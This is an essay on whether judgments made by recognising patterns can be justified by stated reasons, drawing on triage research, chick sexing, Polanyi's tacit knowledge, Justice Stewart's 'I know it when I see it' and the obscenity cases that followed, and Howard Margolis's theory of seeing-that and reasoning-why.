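# Whether judgments made by recognising patterns can be justified by stated reasons

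## Judging correctly without being able to say why

People often judge correctly without being able to say how. Someone can pick out a friend's face in a crowded station but could not describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. A doctor can see that a patient is seriously ill before asking any questions. Chick sexers separate newly hatched female chicks from males by glancing at each bird's rear end. They sort around a thousand an hour, and often cannot say what they saw.

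Philosophers have long argued about whether judgments made by recognising patterns are justified, and whether justification requires reasons that someone can state. A judgment is justified if it is well enough supported that it is right to hold it or act on it. These questions arise in law whenever a judge claims to know something on sight, as Justice Potter Stewart did of obscenity. They also arise for neural networks, programs that learn from examples rather than following written rules, because they can give a correct answer without giving reasons.

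### Likeness and definition

People can classify a case by checking it against a definition's list of conditions. They can also classify it without a definition, by its overall likeness to cases they have met before, which is called pattern recognition. The features that bear on the judgment are called cues, whether or not the person notices using them.

Hospitals use both methods on the same patients. Many emergency departments sort arrivals with the Emergency Severity Index, a procedure of fixed questions. Does this person need a life-saving intervention now? How many hospital resources will the case take? If the heart rate is above 100, or the oxygen saturation below 92%, the nurse must consider a more urgent level, and can later point to the number that decided it. (The procedure isn't rules all the way down: one step asks whether the situation is "high-risk", which takes judgment.)

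*Physicians' Disease Severity Ratings are Non-Inferior to the Emergency Severity Index* (Bingisser, Baerlocher and colleagues, 2020) compared this procedure with doctors' first impressions at the University Hospital in Basel. Before triage began, a doctor took a few seconds to answer the question "How ill does this patient look?" with a number from 0 to 10. Across 6,859 patients, these ratings predicted hospital admission, intensive care and death no worse than the index did, and were if anything better at identifying those who died within thirty days. However, of the 4,254 patients in the two lowest bands of the doctors' ratings, 17 died within the month. Doctors and nurses who rated the same patient agreed only moderately well, and because the same team gave both the rating and the index score, one may have influenced the other.

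In a Danish study, *Comparison of systematic triage with clinical assessment in prediction of short-term mortality* (Iversen, Forberg and colleagues, 2015), phlebotomists, the staff who draw blood, sorted 6,383 admissions by urgency after a look at the patient and the main complaint. Their sorting, which they had learned to do without a medical education, scored 0.73 as a predictor of death within thirty days, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Sorting by trained nurses using the hospital's formal tool scored 0.62.

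First impressions are not reliable in every setting. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling* reports on 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections in English general practices. Clinicians' feeling that something was wrong was associated with signs such as pallor, wheezing and fast breathing, and with more antibiotic prescriptions. But after the researchers adjusted for other factors, the feeling was not associated with whether the child needed to come back. In that setting, it seems to have added little to signs that a clinician could have written down.

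Doctors are often apologetic about being unable to fully explain these judgments. When Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 emergency doctors in Utah for *Physician Variation in Early Sepsis Management*, one said of deciding that a patient is sick, "I wish I could put a nice checklist for you on it." Clinicians can usually supply part of such a checklist. In the interview study *inproTeamED*, doctors and nurses broke their overall impression down into facial expression and posture, skin colour, breathing, alertness and unusual behaviour. A beginner could learn from this list where to look, but not which posture is worrying.

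The chick sexers are in a similar position. *Excess Cockerels in the Context of Legal Regulations, Animal Welfare*, a 2026 review, describes their method. The sexer holds the chick under a strong light, gently presses its abdomen to empty it, turns the vent outward and examines a small bump inside. Trainers point out what to look for and show rare or confusing examples, but qualifying still takes months of supervised practice. (Psychologists have tested how much of the skill a page of instructions can convey.) Yet Horsey's *The art of chicken sexing* quotes a sexer who said of one bird, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

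Horsey thinks the expert does not take in the whole at once, with no parts, and his best evidence comes from reading. Fluent readers feel that they recognise whole words at a glance. But when experimenters asked people whether a word named a flower and then showed them "rows", which sounds like "rose", they often said yes. This suggests they had been turning letters into sounds without noticing. If reading works from separate cues while feeling like a single act, bird-watching and chick sexing may too. "Overall likeness" would then describe what the judge experiences and can report, without settling how the judgment is made.

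Likeness can also mislead. When a bird is too distant to show its markings, bird-watchers identify it by its general look, which they call its "jizz", but they generally want some check on such an identification. Horsey tells of a crowd that gathered to see a wader whose jizz nobody recognised. When the bird landed close by, it turned out to be a very common species that had lost its tail.

### Polanyi's claim

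The best-known account of such abilities comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who held that we can know more than we can tell. Knowledge that people show in what they can do but cannot fully state is usually called tacit knowledge.

Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, begins with skills. A cyclist knows how to stay upright but may have no idea, or the wrong idea, of how they do it. Polanyi explains this by distinguishing two ways of being aware of something. We attend to a whole, such as the ride or a friend's face, by relying on its parts. While we rely on a part we are not attending to it, so we cannot report it. If we switch our attention to it, we can no longer rely on it. A batsman who looks at the bat misses the ball, and a word repeated twenty times loses its meaning.

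Polanyi argues that recognition has the same structure. Any description we can give of an acquaintance would also fit millions of other people, yet we could tell that person from all of them at a glance. The British police of the time had witnesses assemble a likeness from a file of 550 facial features, but used the result only as one clue among others. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union, hesitated when investigators showed him photographs of a suspected accomplice, and recognised the man only from a film of him walking. Polanyi groups diagnosing disease and classifying insects with recognising people, because students learn both by practising under a teacher and cannot learn them from a textbook alone.

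The face example needs a qualification that Polanyi does not make. Young and Burton (2018), in *Are We Face Experts?*, argue that most people are expert only with familiar faces and have limited skill at identifying strangers. This fits fairly well with the idea that we judge by likeness to cases we have met before, since our skill comes more from a great deal of experience with particular people than from a general gift for faces.

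Polanyi also cites an experiment in which Lazarus and McCleary flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, but when asked which syllables those were, they named the wrong ones.

Polanyi grants that studying someone's movements can identify some of the acts that make up a skill, and that this may help in training. He replies that the person already had the skill before anyone made the study. This claim is hard to dispute if it concerns what the knower can say at the time. Polanyi also makes a stronger claim, that analysis is always incomplete and learners must find the knack of combining the pieces unaided. Whether that is true depends partly on evidence, and it may well be truer of cycling than of sorting chicks.

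Whether machines can have tacit knowledge depends on the definition. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, notes that a neural network contains no stored rules that a programmer could read. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine how it handles each input. The answers of a network that sorts cats from dogs may fit a rule about pointy ears and a rule about slitted pupils equally well, so correct answers alone do not show which features it uses. Budding borrows a definition from the philosopher Martin Davies, who holds that a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if a single internal structure produces its responses in all the cases the rule covers. She argues that large language models, which generate text by predicting the next word, can meet a slightly loosened version of this definition. Her main evidence is that when researchers edited a model's stored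 association for one fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, its answers to reworded questions changed too. She leaves open whether this counts as knowledge in any fuller sense.

### What "can you justify it?" asks

Someone who asks a doctor or a chick sexer this question may want to know whether the judgment is well supported, whether the judge can show other people that it is, or whether the judge's stated reasons are the ones that caused the judgment.

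The philosopher William Alston called it a confusion to equate being justified in a belief, which is a condition a person is in, with justifying the belief, which a person does by arguing for it or displaying the grounds. When discussing the causes of belief, philosophers distinguish a reason someone merely has from the reason for which they believe, and they call the link between a belief and the reason for which it is held the basing relation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* (2002), the general view is that a justified belief must be based on a reason, though this is not sufficient. This requirement does not include being able to report the reason.

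Suppose a doctor whose quick impressions have a good record glances at a man and sends him to intensive care. When a colleague asks why, she says that his skin was grey. It was, and grey skin is a bad sign, so the colleague is satisfied. But she had made up her mind at the door, where she could see how he sat and breathed but the light was too poor to show his colour. Her judgment was well supported, and she gave her colleague a good reason to accept it, but that reason played no part in how she reached it. If she had said only that he looked bad, her judgment would have been no worse, though her colleague would have had less reason to accept it.

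A student might fail in the opposite way. He reads the wrong patient's chart and accurately reports the figures that made him call for intensive care. These are his real reasons, and anyone who hasn't noticed the mix-up will find them persuasive, but his judgment about this patient is unsupported.

Different questions about a doctor's judgment need different evidence. Comparing her past impressions with what happened to the patients can show whether her impressions are well supported. Whether she can show this to a colleague depends on what evidence the colleague has. Finding out whether a patient's skin colour influenced her judgment would require varying the colour, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether her judgment changed.

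### Twenty weak cues

A simple calculation shows how much a judge can know without being able to say it. Suppose the doctor's impression draws on twenty weak cues, each of which appears in 65% of patients who are seriously ill and 50% of those who are not. By Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, seeing one cue multiplies the odds of serious illness by 65/50, or 1.3. If the odds start out even, one cue raises the probability of serious illness to only 57%.

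If the cues are independent, meaning that having one doesn't change a patient's chance of having another, either among the seriously ill or among everyone else, the ratios multiply. Twenty cues then give odds of 1.3²⁰, or about 190 to 1, a probability of 99.5%. If the doctor can name only three, those give odds of 1.3³, or about 2.2 to 1, a probability of 69%. A colleague who reasons perfectly from those three should still think there is nearly a one in three chance that the patient is not seriously ill. Nothing the doctor has said is false, and she has good grounds to be almost certain, because the seventeen cues she could not name raise the odds by a further factor of about 87.

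The theologian John Henry Newman described this structure in the nineteenth century, without the numbers. He wrote in *Informal Inference* that most of our certainty about particular matters comes from many independent probabilities "too fine to avail separately", which the mind adds up without listing them. He gave the example of telling two brothers apart by a cue nobody can state. Newman compared this process to summing the plus and minus terms of an algebraic series. The comparison is apt because multiplying odds amounts to adding their logarithms, and a cue against the conclusion subtracts from the total. He conceded that people will weigh the same considerations differently, so they will disagree about what counts as proof.

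Newman specified that the probabilities be independent. This condition is important because cold hands and grey lips, for example, may both come from the same failing circulation, and if they do, seeing the second adds little evidence to seeing the first.

| What the judge has to go on, from even odds | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent cues | 2.2 to 1 | 69% |
| Twenty cues that are really four, each showing up in five ways | 2.9 to 1 | 74% |
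| Twenty cues, each after the first multiplying the odds by only √1.3 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Twenty independent cues | 190 to 1 | 99.5% |

Overlap therefore narrows the gap between what the judge knows and what she can say. If the seventeen unnamed cues merely repeat the three named ones, she has told her colleague everything that matters, the probability is 69%, and she overestimates her evidence if she feels nearly certain. She would struggle to discover this by reflection, because she cannot list the cues to see which overlap. The probability also depends on the starting odds. If only one patient in a hundred is seriously ill, twenty independent cues raise the probability to about 66%, and the three named cues alone raise it to about 2%.

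People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about what explanation the doctor owes her colleague. One view is that the mind first recognises that something is so and then puts together reasons for it. Another is that a judgment needs stated reasons, however it arose, because other people cannot examine or challenge it without them. A third is that a judge with a good track record need not explain anything. A fourth is that the doctor could show her reasons by pointing and comparing cases until her colleague saw what she saw, but could not convey them in a written list.

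## Justice Stewart's remark and the search for an obscenity test

A judge's explanation matters more to the person judged when the judgment can lead to punishment. In 1964 the United States Supreme Court had to decide whether Ohio could punish Nico Jacobellis, a cinema manager in Cleveland Heights, for showing Louis Malle's film *Les Amants* (*The Lovers*). Justice Potter Stewart voted to clear him. In explaining his vote, he said of hard-core pornography, "I know it when I see it."

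Justice William Brennan, who announced the U.S. Supreme Court's judgment, described the film as the story of a woman bored with her marriage who leaves her husband and family for a young archaeologist. Ohio's objections were based almost entirely on one love scene in the last reel. Three judges sitting without a jury had convicted Jacobellis on two counts and fined him a total of $2,500, to be sent to the workhouse if he did not pay. The film had played in about a hundred large cities, including Columbus and Toledo, and at least two prominent critics had ranked it among the best of its year.

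In *Roth v. United States* (1957), the Court had held that the First Amendment does not protect obscenity. Under the *Roth* test, a work is obscene if the average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the dominant theme of the work as a whole appeals to prurient interest, roughly a shameful or morbid interest in sex.

Six justices voted to reverse the conviction and three to uphold it, but no opinion had the support of more than two. Brennan and Goldberg applied *Roth* and found the film not obscene. Black and Douglas thought that governments could not censor obscenity at all. White agreed with the result without giving reasons. (Six justices wrote opinions, and accounts that give the number as seven seem to include White.) Warren, Clark and Harlan dissented.

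Stewart's opinion in *Jacobellis v. Ohio* is a single short paragraph, and most of it is ordinary legal argument. He said that *Roth* could be read in several ways, since the Court had been "trying to define what may be indefinable." From the Court's decisions since then, he inferred that the Constitution allows governments to punish only hard-core pornography. He declined to define that phrase further, adding that "perhaps I could never succeed in intelligibly doing so." He then wrote "I know it when I see it" and found that this film was not hard-core pornography. People often quote the remark as a test of obscenity in general, but Stewart had already replaced that broad and contested category with the much narrower one of hard-core pornography.

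Chief Justice Warren doubted that this helped: "But who can define 'hard core pornography' with any greater clarity than 'obscenity'?" He did not object to undefined terms as such, and pointed out that courts manage reasonably well with "negligence", which has been defined only in general terms. Harlan admitted that he, like his colleagues, found the tests hard to put into words, and that the outcome depends on how the material strikes jurors and judges. He also watched the film, and voted the opposite way from Stewart. Their votes are limited evidence that they perceived the film differently. Harlan would have let a state ban anything its courts had reasonably found fundamentally offensive, so the two may have seen much the same thing and applied different law to it.

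Stewart relied solely on the same paragraph from *Jacobellis* in *Grove Press v. Gerstein* (1964), in which five U.S. Supreme Court justices reversed a Florida ruling against Henry Miller's novel *Tropic of Cancer*. The other four would not have heard the case, so the publisher needed Stewart's vote. His reasons in that paragraph were a legal limit and a report of how one film had looked to him, and only the limit could apply to a book.

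### Gewirtz's defence and Fiss's objection

Critics make two complaints about Stewart's concurrence. The first is that he relied on a gut reaction, so a judge who reacted differently would have decided differently, and nobody could say which of them was right. The second is that he asserted his conclusion without explaining it, so even if his grounds were excellent, neither Ohio officials nor other cinema managers could learn what they were.

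Paul Gewirtz, a law professor at Yale, defended Stewart in *On "I Know It When I See It"* (1996). He argues that Stewart gave reasons up to the last step. This seems right, and a definition would not have removed that step, because someone always has to recognise that a case fits the words. If Stewart had defined hard-core pornography as graphic sex with no artistic purpose, he would still have had to watch the film and see whether the sex was graphic.

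Gewirtz also argues that an easy case does not need a full definition. We can tell that a man two metres tall is tall without saying where tallness begins, and Stewart thought *The Lovers* was far from the boundary of obscenity. But if the case was that easy, a reason should also have been easy to give, and Goldberg gave one in the same case. He wrote that the scene was so "fragmentary and fleeting" that only a censor's alert would make an audience notice anything questionable, and that the rest of the film told a familiar story of an unhappy marriage. A reader can check this reason against the film, even though it does not define obscenity.

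A third argument is that acquitting someone takes less justification than punishing them. If Stewart was wrong to reverse the conviction, Ohio lost one prosecution, whereas wrongly upholding it would have meant that a man paid a fine or went to the workhouse for lawful speech. I think this is the best of Gewirtz's points about the case itself, but it doesn't justify a judge sending someone to prison because he knows pornography when he sees it.

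Gewirtz's broadest claim is that a trained reaction can embody reasons. A judge who has handled many cases may respond to features that matter without listing them, an ability the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn called situation sense. It is hard to find out whether a particular judge has this ability. Researchers in Basel could compare doctors' first impressions with which patients died, but no later event shows whether a film really was obscene. A justice learns how the other eight voted, which measures only consistency.

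Owen Fiss, also at Yale, had already argued for the opposite emphasis in *Reason in All Its Splendor* (1990), a reply to a lecture in which Brennan had praised the role of passion in judging. Fiss held that judges may impose decisions on people who never elected them because judges must hear both sides and justify the result in public. If he is right, a judge who always recognised obscenity correctly would still owe the parties an explanation, because the explanation is part of what entitles the judge to decide. A defender of Stewart can answer that a duty to explain encourages judges to give respectable reasons that had little to do with their votes, and that Stewart at least admitted when he could give no further reasons.

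Gewirtz and Fiss disagree more about what would happen if judges routinely decided cases this way than about *Jacobellis* itself. The Court's next nine years provide some evidence about the likely effects.

### Reversals without reasons

In a 1966 dissent in *Ginzburg v. United States*, Stewart gave more of a definition than he had expected to, adopting a description from the government's brief. Leventhal (1971), in *Huffman v. United States*, calls it the best-known definition of hard-core pornography. The description covers photographs and films that graphically depict sexual intercourse with no pretence of artistic value, comic strips that do the same in exaggerated form, and pamphlets that describe such acts without attempting to portray character or situation.

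The later description is more a list of typical examples than a definition, and its opening word, "include", leaves room for others. Ohio could still have learned a good deal from it about why *The Lovers* was lawful, since the film had a plot, characters and artistic ambitions. Much of what Stewart recognised on sight could evidently be put into words, but the description cannot show whether those features produced his vote in 1964.

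His colleagues did not adopt the description. By 1967, according to Brennan (1973), in *Paris Adult Theatre I v. Slaton*, the justices held six different views:

| Justices | What a government could suppress as obscene |
|---|---|
| Black, Douglas | Nothing |
| Stewart | Hard-core pornography |
| Harlan | Hard-core pornography, if the federal government was acting; for a state, anything its courts had reasonably found fundamentally offensive |
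| Warren, Brennan, Fortas | Material that appeals to prurient interest, is patently offensive by community standards, and is utterly without redeeming social value |
| Clark | Prurient and patently offensive material, with social importance weighed alongside those two factors |
| White | Material whose main theme appeals to prurient interest and exceeds customary limits of candour |

The Court stopped trying to reconcile the justices' tests for obscenity. Starting with *Redrup v. New York* in 1967, it reversed a conviction whenever at least five justices, each applying a separate test, thought the material was not obscene. These reversals were usually a few unsigned lines. In *Central Magazine Sales, Ltd. v. United States* (1967), the only reason given is a citation of *Redrup*. Leventhal listed 24 reversals of this general kind between 1967 and 1970. When the justices did write, they wrote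 separately, and Harlan counted 55 opinions in thirteen obscenity cases.

### Inferring a rule from the outcomes

Harold Leventhal, a federal appeals judge in Washington, had to apply these decisions to a prosecution. In May 1968 a police officer bought two magazines at the Village Book Store, an adults-only shop. The magazines had photographs of pairs of women undressing and embracing. A jury convicted the clerk, Vernon Huffman, and the company's president, Dennis Pryba. Leventhal's court had to decide for itself whether the Constitution protected the magazines, but the Supreme Court had barely explained why it protected other magazines.

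Leventhal searched the outcomes of the Court's cases for features that separated lawful material from unlawful. He relied on lower courts' descriptions of what the justices had seen. Books received broad protection, so he set them aside. The Court had consistently protected photographs of nudity, including those in magazines whose models posed to draw attention to their genitals. It had let convictions stand where photographs showed sexual acts and, in one case, where they showed men with erections, which Leventhal read as a sign of imminent sexual activity. He concluded that photographs can be obscene if they show sexual activity, under way or about to begin, but not if they show only nudity.

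The defendants had proposed a more direct comparison, between the magazines on trial and 26 that the Supreme Court had already cleared, but the trial judge would not let the jury make it. Leventhal upheld that ruling. The cleared magazines were what the trade called "singles", with one model in each picture, while those on trial were "duals", and two models together are more likely to represent sexual activity. Even when judging by likeness, he had to give a reason, because he had to say which likenesses counted. He upheld the convictions in October 1971.

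Leventhal's rule lasted less than a year. The Supreme Court reversed two more convictions, again citing *Redrup*. The rule could explain the reversal in *Burgin v. South Carolina*, which concerned pictures of single women, but not the one in *Wiener and Dulin v. California*, where the photographs showed at least simulated sexual activity. In August 1972 Leventhal's court granted a rehearing and admitted that the decision had left it "groping for a possible basis". It speculated that the simulation might have been too obvious to be prurient, or that the state court had failed to specify what was offensive.

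The defendants had argued all along for a different rule, under which the Constitution protects all material short of hard-core pornography unless someone sells it to minors, forces it on unwilling adults or panders in advertising it. That rule fitted the new reversals better. The two rules had agreed on most of the earlier cases and gave different results only on a new one, like the rules about pointy ears and slitted pupils that Budding describes.

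Some of Leventhal's evidence was also poor. Several of his examples of unprotected material were cases that the Supreme Court had declined to hear, which normally implies no view of the merits. And there may have been no single rule to find, since five justices applying several different tests can produce a pattern of rulings that none of them would accept as a statement of the law. His failure therefore shows how little an outsider can learn from verdicts given without reasons, but it is not good evidence that an individual judge's perception cannot be described.

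### The *Miller* test

In *Miller v. California* (1973), five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court finally agreed on a test. A jury must ask whether the average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to prurient interest; whether it depicts or describes, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that state law specifically defines; and whether, as a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Jurors could apply their own community's standards to the first two questions. The Court gave examples of what a state might prohibit, such as patently offensive depictions of "ultimate sexual acts", real or simulated, and said that nobody would be prosecuted except over material that depicts or describes hard-core sexual conduct.

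The majority had thus adopted the limit that Stewart proposed in 1964. Stewart dissented.

Because of the new wording, Leventhal reversed Huffman's and Pryba's convictions in his last opinion in the case, *Vernon Walker Huffman, Appellant, v. United States of America, Appellee* (1974), six years after the officer's purchase. The jury had heard only that the pictures must go "substantially beyond customary limits of candor", with no mention of specific sexual conduct. Leventhal also had grave doubts that the photographs fell within the new limits, because they showed no penetration of any kind.

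But judges applying the test still relied on recognition. In *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974), the Supreme Court overturned a conviction for showing *Carnal Knowledge*, a mainstream Hollywood film, holding that this was "simply not" the public portrayal of hard-core sexual conduct that *Miller* had made punishable. The statement has much the same form as Stewart's verdict on *The Lovers*, although by 1974 readers could consult a list of examples to see what the film was being compared with.

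### Fair notice

On the day the Court decided *Miller*, Brennan gave up the attempt to define obscenity that he had begun sixteen years earlier in his *Roth* opinion. He explained why in his dissent in *Paris Adult Theatre I*, a case about two films at an Atlanta cinema. He wrote that the justices had assumed they "know it when [we] see it", but were "manifestly unable to describe it in advance" without using concepts too elusive to separate lawful speech from unlawful. Stewart joined the dissent, although it treated his own phrase as part of the problem.

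Brennan's main concern was fair notice, which requires a criminal law to let people know beforehand what it forbids. He quoted Black's complaint that, after fourteen separate opinions in three cases in 1966, not even the most learned judge could predict whether the Court would find particular material obscene. Brennan thought agreement among the justices would not have solved this problem, because any test must use terms like "prurient interest" and "serious literary value", whose meaning varies with the experience and outlook of whoever applies them. Vague law also leads to erratic enforcement and makes cautious publishers suppress lawful work that might fall near the line. This suppression helps to answer Warren's comparison with negligence, since the public loses more when a bookseller is too careful than when a driver is.

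At trial, Huffman and Pryba offered evidence that a lawyer had told them the magazines were not obscene. The judge excluded it, and Leventhal's court agreed, because a conviction required only that sellers knew what was in the magazines, not that they knew the contents were illegal. A bookseller could therefore commit a crime without notice, even after studying the pictures, taking legal advice, and comparing the magazines with ones the Supreme Court had cleared.

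This objection holds even if the judge's perception is flawless. A doctor's first impression can be useful to a patient who could not have predicted it, because the patient does not have to arrange his life around it, but a bookseller has to act before the judge has looked. The most obvious way to help the bookseller is to describe in advance what is obscene, though decided cases can also give some guidance. A federal appeals court in Boston inferred from the unexplained reversals that no photograph of a nude woman could be obscene, however she posed, if it showed no sexual activity. Booksellers could have relied on that, but the earlier cases gave no guidance when someone published a different sort of picture, and booksellers would then have learned more from a stated reason than from another verdict.

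Brennan concluded that governments should not suppress sexual material outright, but left open how far they could go to protect children and unwilling adults. The Court has never adopted his position, and *Miller* remains the constitutional test. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court upheld, 6–3, a Texas law that requires websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. Texas defined that category by adapting *Miller*'s three parts to minors. The same year, Senator Mike Lee and Representative Mary Miller introduced the Interstate Obscenity Definition Act, a version of a bill Lee first proposed in 2022. The bill would remove community standards and patent offensiveness from the federal definition and replace them with a test of whether a work depicts sexual acts with the "objective intent" to arouse. Congress cannot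 narrow the First Amendment by statute, so if the bill passed, the Court would have to decide whether the new definition covered speech that *Miller* protects.

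## Howard Margolis: recognition comes first and reasons come after

Stewart said he knew the material on sight when he voted to clear *The Lovers* in 1964, but he did not adopt a description of it until 1966. Howard Margolis, who taught public policy at the University of Chicago, thought that people generally judge in this order. They first recognise that something is so, which he called seeing-that. If someone asks, or a doubt arises, they then explain why, which he called reasoning-why.

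In *Patterns, Thinking, and Cognition* (1987), Margolis proposed a general theory in which all thinking is pattern recognition. He held that thinking is a-logical, meaning that its results may agree with logic but it does not work by applying logical rules. If he was right, the reasons people give when asked to justify a judgment usually played no part in producing it.

### Jumping to a pattern

On Margolis's account, each person has a repertoire of patterns, and each pattern has cues that prompt it. When enough cues appear, the person settles on the pattern without taking in everything else. Margolis called this "jumping". The jacket of his book showed a puzzle-picture with a man hidden in it. A viewer who finds the man sees him suddenly, without listing the patches of light and dark and inferring that they make a figure.

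People may check a judgment after recognising a pattern. The psychologist Dominic Massaro explains in his review of *Patterns, Thinking, and Cognition* that reasoning-why can involve looking for further cues or looking more closely at some of them.

The doctor with twenty weak cues illustrates the risk of jumping. Each cue she finds multiplies the odds of serious illness by 1.3. Suppose she starts from even odds and decides once she is 90% sure. If the first nine cues she looks for are all present, the odds reach 1.3⁹, or about 10.6 to 1, and she calls the patient seriously ill. But each cue is absent in 35% of seriously ill patients and 50% of the others, so each absence multiplies the odds by 0.7. If the other eleven are all absent, the odds fall to about 0.2 to 1, a probability of 17%. Such a reversal would be rare if the cues usually occur together, because the first nine would then be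 a good guide to the rest.

Margolis's boldest claim was that following rules is a kind of recognition, rather than recognition being very fast rule-following. For example, a triage nurse may have a rule that she must consider a more urgent level if a patient's heart rate is above 100. To follow it, she has to recognise the number on the monitor as a heart rate, and 104 as more than 100. She could look up further rules for doing this, but she would have to recognise when those applied.

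His own argument drew on evolution. Natural selection cannot plan ahead, so it adapts structures that already exist, and an ability that looks entirely new need not depend on a new kind of mechanism. Margolis arranged the abilities on a ladder with seven steps:

| Step | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Feedback | A signal drives a response directly: the more light enters a moth's eye, the harder its wing beats, and it flies towards the light |
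| Pattern recognition | Many neurons interact, so that many different inputs can lead to many different responses; this began about 500 million years ago |
| Learning | Experience changes the responses, which are no longer fixed |
| Choice | The animal can respond in more than one way, for example by fighting or fleeing |
| Judgment | The choosing takes place entirely inside the animal, and consciousness begins to play a role |
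| Reasoning | Judgment combines with language |
| Calculation | Reasoning becomes abstract, as in logic and mathematics |

The ladder makes it plausible that reasoning grew out of recognition, but does not prove it, and some evidence counts against it. Horsey's fluent readers seem to have been sounding words out without noticing, which looks more like following a rule than recognising a pattern. Massaro contrasts Margolis with the psychologist Irvin Rock, who thought perception is itself a kind of thinking. Even if Margolis was right about how people come to answer 56 when asked for seven times eight, arithmetic still determines whether the answer is correct.

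Margolis compared a person making a conscious choice to a baseball pitcher. The catcher signals which pitch to throw, and the pitcher throws it unless the signal looks wrong and he shakes his head. Margolis thought people likewise act on judgments whose origin they cannot observe, and understand their everyday choices no better than a pitcher understands the catcher's.

Massaro agrees that people explain their own behaviour badly. As a graduate student he asked subjects to predict which light would come on next. The order was random, but the subjects concluded that it was highly regular. This shows that they were wrong about the lights. It is weaker evidence that they misdescribed their own thinking, since they may really have based their guesses on the regularities they imagined. (Other psychologists have tested such self-reports more directly.)

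The pitcher in the comparison also has a veto. A doctor uses the same kind of veto when she jumps to "seriously ill" and then looks for the remaining eleven cues. She may be right to change her mind even though she cannot say what first alarmed her.

### The Linda problem

Margolis tried out his theory on puzzles that most people get wrong. In the best known, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Is she more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller and a feminist?

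Most people wrongly choose the second. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the combination cannot be more probable than "bank teller" alone. If 20 of every 1,000 women like Linda are bank tellers and 18 of those 20 are feminists, the probabilities are 2% for "bank teller" and 1.8% for the combination. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

Margolis thought that an odd answer like this is nearly always "a reasonably logical response to another question", one that matters in the person's own life. "Probable" can refer to the chance of winning a bet, but people also use it to mean believable. Outside a laboratory, someone who hears a description of Linda usually wants to know which account of her makes sense, and "bank teller and feminist" fits the description better than "bank teller" does. Like the student who read the wrong patient's chart, people who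 jump to this everyday question have good grounds for their answer, but they are answering a different question from the one asked.

Margolis proposed a new version of the question to bring out the betting sense of "likely". People first read that, according to a personnel survey, fewer than 1% of clerical workers in banks have personality profiles like Linda's. They then choose the statement that is more likely to win them a $10 prize, which they collect if their choice is correct, even if the other statement is correct too. Margolis expected people to stop making the mistake, because "likely" now applies to winning the prize rather than to the descriptions of Linda.

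Massaro points out that Margolis presented no results for this version. Even if more people had answered it correctly, it would have been hard to tell why, because the new wording makes several changes at once. It adds money and a warning about how few bank workers resemble Linda, and it rules out another natural misreading, in which "bank teller" means a bank teller who is not a feminist. Massaro adds that Tversky and Kahneman would have accepted much of Margolis's diagnosis, since they too thought people were judging by how similar Linda was to each description. The remaining disagreement is largely over whether to call that an error.

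Massaro's more serious objection is that the theory has no predictive power. He based this on another puzzle, in which an experimenter lays out four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and asks which ones you must turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other." Margolis found a real-life situation that would make sense of each selection people might make. Massaro found these interpretations convincing, but concluded that the theory could accommodate any result.

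The objection applies less to the reworded Linda problem, because Margolis's theory predicts that people will get it right. The missing results matter because, without them, Margolis had mostly explained answers he already knew about. That is a poor test of a theory in which people are good at finding explanations afterwards.

### Experts, the public and risk

A person's patterns can also prevent them from seeing something. In one of Margolis's examples from the history of science, biologists who saw species as sharply separate kinds found it hard to accept evolution. According to Massaro's summary, Charles Lyell's geology helped Darwin because it explained the present landscape as the result of slow, continuous change, a pattern Darwin could apply to living things.

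In *Dealing with Risk* (1996), Margolis used the same approach to explain why experts and the public disagree stubbornly about dangers such as nuclear waste. The usual explanation was that experts count expected deaths, while other people also care whether a risk is voluntary, whether it threatens future generations and whether they can trust the authorities. In *A New Account of Expert/Lay Conflicts of Risk Intuition* (1997), an article summarising the book, he asked whether these concerns cause people's fears or only help to defend them.

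His main example was trust. People who reject an official's reassurances naturally say they don't trust the official, but the disbelief may have come first. Polls showed Americans were losing trust in government and companies while still trusting doctors and scientists. Yet when panels of distinguished doctors and scientists gave reassuring reports on these disputed risks, the public was hardly more reassured. Margolis inferred that something about the issues themselves made reassurance hard to believe.

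Margolis thought people tend to notice only one side of a choice about risk. If they see both the danger and the cost of avoiding it, they weigh one against the other. If they see only the danger, they think "better safe than sorry", and if they see only the cost, they think "waste not, want not". If they see neither, they leave the matter to others. People can easily imagine someone with cancer, but have little sense of what else the Department of Energy could have done with a million dollars it spent on a clean-up.

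What people already see as dangerous also affects what evidence they come across. In 1986 a truck carrying low-level nuclear waste took a wrong turn in New York and got stuck under an overpass. Nobody was hurt and nothing leaked, but officials investigated intensively and the local press covered the story. Anyone already worried about nuclear waste could then cite the accident as a reason.

Margolis predicted that people would change their minds if something made them see the side they had neglected. The University of Chicago Magazine's *Calculated Risk* (1996) describes one of his cases. Residents of Aspen, Colorado, a former mining town, at first wanted the lead-contaminated soil removed. Once they understood how badly the work would disrupt the town, they listened to scientists who said the lead was a minor risk, smaller than that from the heavy trucks needed to remove it. In another case,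 members of the public pressed Congress to stop a ban on saccharin, although it counted as a carcinogen by the usual regulatory standards.

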